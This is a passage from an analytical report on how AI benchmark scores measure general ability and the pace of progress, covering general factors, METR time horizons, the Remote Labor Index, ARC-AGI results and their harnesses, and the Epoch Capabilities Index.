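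Krakauer thinks the general factor is splitting as developers specialise. On a set of four tests, the share of variation in scores that it explains fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. But the later group has only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor. All four were also strong. When models differ little in general ability, small quirks make up more of the variation, so the general factor's share can fall even if the abilities are related in the same way as before.

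His other evidence for specialisation is that, after he removed the general factor from the five-test table, 7 of the 10 correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all 10. Krakauer sees real trade-offs between abilities here, but most of this result is arithmetic. Because the five loadings are almost equal, each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, so a model that does better than predicted on one test has to do worse than predicted on another. This alone forces an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The positive correlations are more interesting because they occur despite this effect. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and programming (0.53).

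### Growth without transfer

Scores can rise together even if the abilities behind them have nothing in common. Suppose training in programming never helps with biology, and vice versa. Customers want both, so every developer adds data and computation for both each year. Newer models will be better at both than older ones, and models from richer developers will be better at both than those from poorer ones.

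If differences in developers' budgets contribute 4 units of variance to each subject's score, and independent differences contribute 1 unit, the correlation between any two subjects is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Even without any transfer between subjects, a general factor would then explain 84% of the variation across five such subjects, which is more than Haznitrama and colleagues found. Among developers with equal budgets, the correlation would be zero.

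Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, raising one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and do so because customers expect a model to have many. The scores would look about the same in either world. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries stronger evidence, but this isn't conclusive either, because that training might still transfer well to other tasks.

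Krakauer tried to remove one common cause, the passage of time. For each test, he fitted a straight line to scores by release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. All ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. So the factor doesn't only reflect newer models being better. It could still reflect spending, because a cheap small model and an expensive flagship can come out in the same month, and the flagship's developer will have spent more on every subject.

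An experiment can separate the two explanations more directly. When Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model only on mathematics, reinforcement learning raised its scores in other subjects, while training by imitation mostly lowered them. This suggests that different abilities at least partly share a common basis, but how much they rise together depends on the training method.

Epoch AI proposes a second approach, which is to find a test of something unusual and check whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. In the deep world, better models should do better on the test even though no developer prepared for it. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. Tests that the leading models do badly on also get more attention than tests they do well on, which creates a selection effect.

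Haznitrama and colleagues' main experiment suggests what such a test might find. They adapted three psychological tests for language models: completing a grid of patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard AI tests. This favours the deep world, although descriptions of all three tests have been in print for decades and were surely in the models' training data.

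The picture version of the pattern test, however, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard average but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual puzzles. Visual reasoning might therefore be a partly separate ability. But the first correlation comes from at most ten models and the second from six. With so few models, the true correlation with the standard average could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

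Forecasters don't always need to know whether they are in the deep world or the contingent one. Developers will probably keep investing in programming and mathematics, so the general factor should predict next year's scores in those subjects either way. The difference matters for skills that few customers pay for, which would improve in the deep world but not in the contingent one. It also matters if investment slows. In the contingent world, as Epoch AI puts it, every point on every test "must be paid for", so progress would remain broad only as long as developers kept spending on a broad range of skills.

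### Correlated scores and unequal levels

Even a perfect general factor wouldn't make a model equally good at everything. If three successive models score 90, 92 and 94 on one test and 5, 7 and 9 on another, the correlation between the tests is exactly 1, but all three models do very well on the first test and very badly on the second. The method starts by rescaling the scores, which removes each test's average and therefore any information about which tests are hard for the models.

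One way to compare levels in different fields is to convert them into human working time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons in several fields from published test scores. If h is the horizon and t is the time a person needs for a task, then

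odds of success = e^(β · log₂(h/t))

When METR had only a model's overall percentage on a test, it assumed a typical β of 0.6, which means that doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 45%. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete a four-hour task about 23% of the time.

On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was doubling much more slowly, about every 20 months.

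The first two groups show how abilities can rise together while staying far apart. If horizons double every four months, an ability with a horizon 50 times shorter than another's needs 5.6 doublings, or almost two years, to reach the other's current level. This fits METR's remark that computer use was about two years behind. Self-driving was falling further behind. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold.

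These estimates are rough, particularly for computer use. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the two computer-use tests, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so the short horizon may partly reflect poor tools. The levels are also well out of date, but the unevenness probably persists. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it keeps current, METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The 2025 comparison also covered only fields that have suitable tests. METR notes that these tests mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

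*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people more broadly, using tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Ten areas of ability each count for up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% would be AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

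GPT-5 had full marks in two areas and none in another. Between the two models, scores rose by 1 to 7 points in seven of the ten areas and didn't change in the other three. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) names long-term memory storage as a prominent weakness and argues that GPT-5 clearly doesn't meet the definition of AGI, because that definition requires parity in every area. GPT-5's total of 57% doesn't help to predict when a model will reach 100%, because the last 10 points might all be in one area that hasn't improved since 2023.

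Raw percentages from different tests are even harder to compare. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Both tests measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the simplest explanation for the gap is that ExploitGym is harder. A gap between a model's scores on a history test and a chemistry test could also arise because one test is harder.

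Gains have the same problem as levels. Astra scored 21.5 points higher on ExploitBench and 12.1 points higher on ExploitGym than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for cybersecurity. The ExploitBench gain could have been larger if scores weren't capped at 100%.

In the pattern test, people averaged 81% with pictures but only about 44% when Haznitrama and colleagues wrote the patterns as text. Only nine people took each text version, but the direction of the difference is clear. The models did better with text, so the unevenness can't simply come from one version being harder for everyone. In the search for hidden tokens, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the team added a text description to the picture, even though the text contained no new information.

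### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete entire paid projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs run it together. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

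When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest rate so far. This is a rapid increase, but only part of it is due to better models. The newer models also had a better harness, in which a second agent criticises the work and the first revises it. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

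At first, a high general ability score was a poor guide to how well a model would do this work. Epoch AI recalls that Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a table showing that it led on 19 varied tests. Yet its automation rate was 1.25%, below the 2.08% of the older Grok 4. That gap is the difference between three projects and five, and a test that nearly every model fails can't separate good models from bad ones.

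The projects also don't fit the idea of a time horizon, a single number for the length of task that AI can handle. Models fail more often on programming tasks that take people longer, but their success rate on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall with project length. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. A time horizon may therefore work well within programming but badly across a whole economy.

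In one project, a client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. An automated judge would probably miss this unless it could open the model in the right software. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human judges.

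Even a high rate on this index would leave some of a profession's work untested. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much of a real job is finding out what needs doing.

### The average and the weakest step

Imagine two systems that each have to carry out a job with four steps. The first succeeds at each step 60% of the time. The second succeeds at the four steps 98%, 95%, 42% and 5% of the time. Both average 60%. If the job needs every step and the successes are independent, the chance of finishing it is the product of the four numbers:

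| Success at each step (%) | Average | All four steps | All four, if a person does the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60% | 13% | 22% |
| 98, 95, 42, 5 | 60% | 2% | 39% |

The first system finishes more than six times as many jobs as the second when each works alone, but the second does much better than the first when a person does the weakest step and never fails at it. An uneven system can therefore be very useful to workers without being able to replace them.

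In practice, the steps aren't independent. A confusing brief makes all of them harder, so failures cluster in the same jobs and the completion rate is higher than the product of the steps' success rates. It still can't exceed the success rate of the weakest step, which is 5% for the second system. Retrying can help if there is a way to recognise a success. Ten independent attempts at a step with a 5% success rate would succeed at least once 40% of the time.

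The average is the right summary when each task is useful by itself. It works for forecasting how many of a company's separate small requests a model will handle, or how the model will score on a new test that resembles the old ones. It also suits a marking scheme that gives credit for parts of a task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used such a scheme on Epoch's own work, including graphic design and research planning. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but they could have finished far fewer than 65% of the tasks to a usable standard.

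A forecast of when AI will do a whole job alone depends most on the weakest necessary step. METR similarly argues that the date when AI research or the economy is automated is likely to depend on how fast the last skills improve. Raising the second system's success at its weakest step from 5% to 50% would increase its completion rate from 2% to 20%. The same 45-point gain on the step where it succeeds 42% of the time would increase the completion rate only to 4%, although the average would rise by the same amount.

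This can make progress look sudden or slow depending on the measure. If the success rate on the weakest step doubles each year, from 5% to 40% over three years, and nothing else changes, the average rises from 60% to 69% while the completion rate rises from 2% to 16%. The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index could have risen from 2.5% to 15.8% this way or because every step improved at once, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

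## Can general models learn tasks they were not trained for?

Most of the tests described so far measure what a model can already do. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that such tests can't measure intelligence, because developers with enough training data or hand-written rules can make a system very good at almost any task they know about in advance. That skill may not help the system with the next task. In an interview quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), Chollet calls intelligence a process and skill "the output of that process".

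He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew or had built in before learning the task, and experience is what it took in while learning it. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test differs from that experience. Suppose two systems each have 10 units of priors and reach the same skill, one after 1,000 units of experience and the other after 10. Adding priors and experience gives denominators of 1,010 and 20, so the second system is about 50 times as efficient, although they would score the same on an ordinary test.

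In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence*, one speaker doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. That may well be right, but efficient learning still matters for forecasting, because a system that learns efficiently can enter fields for which nobody has prepared training data.

Gato's 604 tasks are little evidence that general models can learn tasks they were not trained for, because DeepMind trained Gato on data from every one of them. Gato's context was also too short for it to learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, so it needed fine-tuning for each new task.

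### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system, because it measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, and no general procedure can find that program. His puzzle set, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1), is instead designed to hold the formula's denominator roughly constant. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as simple geometry and the idea that objects persist, and each gives the solver a few examples.

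An example is a pair of grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The miniature puzzle below, invented for illustration, uses 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red, with a slash between rows:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 1 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 / 0 1 0 / 0 1 0 |
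| Example 2 | 0 0 0 / 2 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 2 2 2 / 0 0 0 |
| Test | 0 0 1 / 0 0 0 / 2 0 0 | ? |

Red extends to the right in the second example, so the rule can't be that every coloured cell extends downwards, as a solver might think after seeing only the first. In the test, blue should therefore fill the right-hand column and red the bottom row, but the examples don't show which colour gets the corner where they meet. The answer is either 0 0 1 / 0 0 1 / 2 2 1 or 0 0 1 / 0 0 1 / 2 2 2. Real tasks can be ambiguous too, which is why ARC-AGI-2 allows two attempts, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

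The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first set, but its puzzles combine several rules or require the solver to interpret symbols. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on an average task from the first set and about 300 seconds on one from the second. More than 400 untrained people tried the second set, and each task was solved by at least two of them within two attempts.

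ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. In the game tu93, for example, the player is in a maze with guards and moving patrols, and has to discover by trial and error how to move, what the guards do and what ends the level. Later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set.

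The score for a completed level is

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. A cap stops very short solutions from earning much more than full marks. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count, so thinking is free. Later levels have more weight in a game's score.

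To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, it then ranked the people who completed it by how few actions they took and used the upper median as h.

The foundation's report that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people finished each game, not that a typical person would finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate seems more plausible than Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%.

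### The scores from 2020 to November 2026

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow at first. The best language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The breakthrough came that December with o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Scores on the next two versions rose much faster. The ARC-AGI-3 column gives results with ARC Prize's standard harness:

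| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Best models | about 3% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% |

The first entry for ARC-AGI-3 is a revised score. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the best result. The foundation changed the baseline to the upper median in April, and its revised table has Opus 4.6 in first place. Both scores are close to zero. In games with five levels, an agent could earn 0.5% by finishing only the first level of about one game in 13 as efficiently as a human.

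By late November, ARC Prize listed several models at or near the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3: Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. The list doesn't name the harness, but its 99.95% score for GPT-6 matches Astra's result with a different harness, not the 62.7% in the table above. The newer scores may also come from that harness.

### 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one called Provider Adapter. The model and games were the same, but the harnesses handled memory differently. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and summarises a long history instead of cutting it off.

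In July, OpenAI complained about two settings in the official harness. The harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame of the game has 4,096 cells, so at about one character per cell, the model could see at most the last 42 frames. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

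The effect on Astra was even larger. Using Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort with the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817, or about $340 per game, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run. People received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison combines the effects of two changes, a better model and a better memory. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large increase.

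TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction, because some harnesses do contain the solution. One built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, because its designers had tuned it on a few public games. Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no strategies for the games. Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

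The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies and dates, although losing their reasoning between moves may hurt some companies' models more than others. Provider Adapter seems the fairer test of whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game, since the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize now reports results with both.

### New ability or practice at the format

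The foundation suspects that practice raised the scores on the first two versions. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, the model would find very little new in the real test. The foundation cites the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours even though the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. This shows that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but not how much they added to the score. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so a model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web text.

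Private test sets prevent a model from memorising the answers, but they can't prevent this kind of practice if the private puzzles resemble the public ones. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 games and made the 110 private ones harder, with largely different mechanics. Sol's standard score was 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones. Half of the private games are "semi-private" because testers send them to the companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The published scores of frontier models come from this half, and the foundation reserves the other half for its own competition.

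Cost is another possible clue. ARC Prize reported that the 2025 winner of that competition used a small model to score 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives late-2025 results of 37.6% at $2.20 and 54% at $30. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90% at what Alberto calls a negligible cost. If he is right about the cost, the newest models aren't simply trying more answers. But a model that had practised on a million similar puzzles would also be cheap to run, because the price per task excludes training. Chollet's formula would count that practice as experience, in the denominator.

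GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, a later model on ARC Prize's list, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. If a high score on the grid puzzles reflected a general ability to learn new rules, these models should probably have done better at the games. Poor memory explains part of the difference for Sol, and exploring may be harder than working from examples. Still, the results suggest that much of the models' skill at grid puzzles was specific to those puzzles.

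Similar doubts arose about the ARC-AGI-3 games when Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July. ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. The article also reported results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in an unusual way.

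Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one unusual game could be an isolated failure, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the discrepancy could come from ARC-AGI-3's scoring, which turns moderate gains in efficiency into large gains in score. An agent that cuts its actions from three times the human baseline to one and a half times raises its score on a level from 11% to 44%.

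Astra's results are harder to explain by practice alone, because memorised solutions wouldn't produce them on games the model hadn't seen. With Provider Adapter, it solved nearly all the private games, and in the run at maximum effort it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It recorded the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test with a code interpreter, it wrote a maze solver for tu93, added rules for combat and patrols as it met them, and checked its predictions against what happened.

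OpenAI could still have taught Astra to explore small grid games by training it on thousands of them. Only the first scores, from March 2026, come from models whose developers had little chance to prepare for the full benchmark, though those developers had seen three preview games the summer before. Those scores were all below 1%. The later results show that models can learn the rules of a new game once their developers know roughly what kind of game to expect. This ability is much broader than Gato's, but it falls short of learning a kind of task that nobody prepared for.

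Practice in one genre of game might gradually produce a broader skill. Ning compares the games to programming, where developers first mastered short exercises, then contests, and eventually built agents that do real software work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure little beyond aptitude for those puzzles. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games, with their fixed rules and goals, lack the complexity of the real world.

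### Learning on the job

In late 2025, several prominent people in AI argued that models learn less well than their high test scores suggest. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise far worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like the first. He also said that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain how quickly people learn to drive, since it had a long time to shape human vision and movement, but people also learn mathematics and programming from little data, and those skills are too recent for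 evolution to have shaped.

That October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that a user can't tell a model something once and expect it to remember, because whatever it learns in a conversation stays in the context window and disappears afterwards. People somehow turn a day's experience into lasting knowledge, perhaps during sleep. Karpathy expected fixing the memory problem and the other weaknesses of AI agents to take about a decade.

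Patel based his case on the fact that laboratories were paying for custom training in skills such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argued that this would make little sense if their models were about to learn on the job as people do. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already have enough knowledge of it and a way to check answers exactly, and that both are expensive to provide. Progress in each field would then depend on investment in that field.

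The Astra results are the strongest evidence so far against the claim about sample efficiency. Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline, even though that baseline excludes people who failed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient than AI, and concedes that this was wrong. But the comparison counts only experience inside the game and leaves out Astra's training, which Sutskever's complaint is mostly about.

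How much experience a model needs with a new task arguably matters more for the pace of progress than how much training it had beforehand. A laboratory can train a model once and copy it for every customer, whereas each person has to learn separately. If a trained model could learn any new job from a few hours of experience, it wouldn't matter much that its training had used more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Astra has learned this efficiently only in small games with fixed rules, which people typically play for less than ten minutes.

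The results from the two harnesses are also relevant to Karpathy's point. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its notes and 98.6% when it also kept its reasoning, with the same weights. Some of its apparent inability to learn was therefore a failure to retain what it had learned, which better software fixed. Developers might be able to improve retention much further with larger contexts and better notes, without changing the weights during use.

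It is unknown whether this approach would work for a job that takes months to learn. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this, because the agent's memory covers only one game at a time. A better test would have one copy of a model play 50 games in a row while keeping its notes, then compare its actions on the next five games with those of a fresh copy. To test lasting learning at work, an employer could compare a model that has spent three months on real projects with one that has just started.

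## Has progress sped up, and is generality the reason?

A model can learn unfamiliar games, replace specialists and lead on dozens of tests without AI as a whole improving faster than before. Two dated scores give only one rate of progress, so a claim that progress has accelerated needs at least three, and more if the scores are noisy. The scores must all be on the same scale, and a one-point gain must represent the same amount of improvement anywhere on it.

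### Straight lines and curves

Suppose that the longest task AI can complete doubles every four months:

| Month | Longest task (hours) | Gain in hours | Doublings since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

When the doubling time is constant, each gain in hours is twice as big as the one before, but the number of doublings per year stays the same. People who disagree about whether AI is accelerating may therefore only be using different scales. Researchers usually count doublings, and by that standard progress accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter.

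A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Benjamin Todd gives an example from company revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it.

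### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistical model behind it, in which a model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a · (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model scores 50% when C equals D. If a is 1 and C rises in steps of 1 from D − 3 to D + 3, the scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. On this one test, steady progress would look like an acceleration followed by a slowdown. Estimating C from many tests of different difficulty avoids most of this distortion.

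Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The scale is least certain at the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet. That could also make the models that do well on them look somewhat more capable than they are.

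According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis, updated in September 2026, instead separates reasoning models from other models. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Among models without this kind of reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year.

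The April date comes five months before the first reasoning model, as one would expect if Epoch AI fitted a line that can bend but not jump. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived and then rose faster, and such a line fits a jump best by bending upwards before it.

The acceleration seems to have happened once and then stopped. These rates come from the scores in Epoch AI's table:

| From | To | Change in ECI | Points a year |
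|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | o1-mini (September 2024) | 126.2 to 136.6 | 7.0 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 136.6 to 150.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 150.0 to 162.5 | 14.9 |

Epoch AI later gave GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 167, a gain of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. The 90% interval for Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the last rate in the table could be anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year. A moderate further acceleration could easily go unnoticed in these scores.

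### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has units that are easier to understand. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon by release date, and the slope gives the doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced part of its set of tasks and estimated the horizons of 14 models again:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
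|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

For the longest period, METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. The resulting doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, also covers the faster recent years, so recent progress differs more from progress before 2024 than the table shows. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, close to METR's figure for the period since 2023.

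Changing the tasks cut the estimated doubling time between the same two models from about 160 days to about 110. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old tasks (138 minutes against 8.5) and 59 times on the new ones (214 minutes against 3.6), with 21 months between the models. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall, though they come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The 89-day figure also depends on a small number of models, and METR published no confidence interval for it.

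METR has too few hard tasks to measure the newest models well. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, and METR revised some recent estimates downwards by up to 20% that March. When a model completes nearly every task, METR can only give a lower bound. It reported "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, and considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. METR's estimates therefore can't show whether progress sped up again later that year.

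Both measures show faster progress from 2024. Epoch AI dates the change to April on its own index and October on METR's, where progress became 40% faster. However, METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are much cleaner than real work and that agents did worse on messier tasks.

### Why 2024?

Generality is unlikely to be the main cause of the acceleration. Gato came out in May 2022, about two years before either measure changed, and the later acceleration came from language models. GPT-4 was already very broad in March 2023. The non-reasoning models of the next year and a half covered much the same range of tasks as the reasoning models that followed, but improved less than half as fast. Because breadth hardly changed, it can't by itself explain the change in pace.

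Reinforcement learning on reasoning fits the timing much better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of progress, checked how well each curve predicted the following months, then added another observation and repeated the test. On three measures (the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

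But several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the analysis doesn't establish a precise rate. It also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because within a few months developers used more of it, trained models to write out their reasoning, and let them use more computation on each answer.

More computing power for training contributes a lot to progress, but it is a less convincing explanation of the change. Ruan and colleagues found that ability rises with the logarithm of training computation, so if developers quadruple computation every year, ability rises in a straight line. Doubling the slope would require multiplying it by 16 each year. Steady exponential growth in computing power can therefore sustain progress but not accelerate it. A single unusually large training run could still produce a jump that looks like acceleration for a few months, a possibility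 Todd raises for Claude Mythos.

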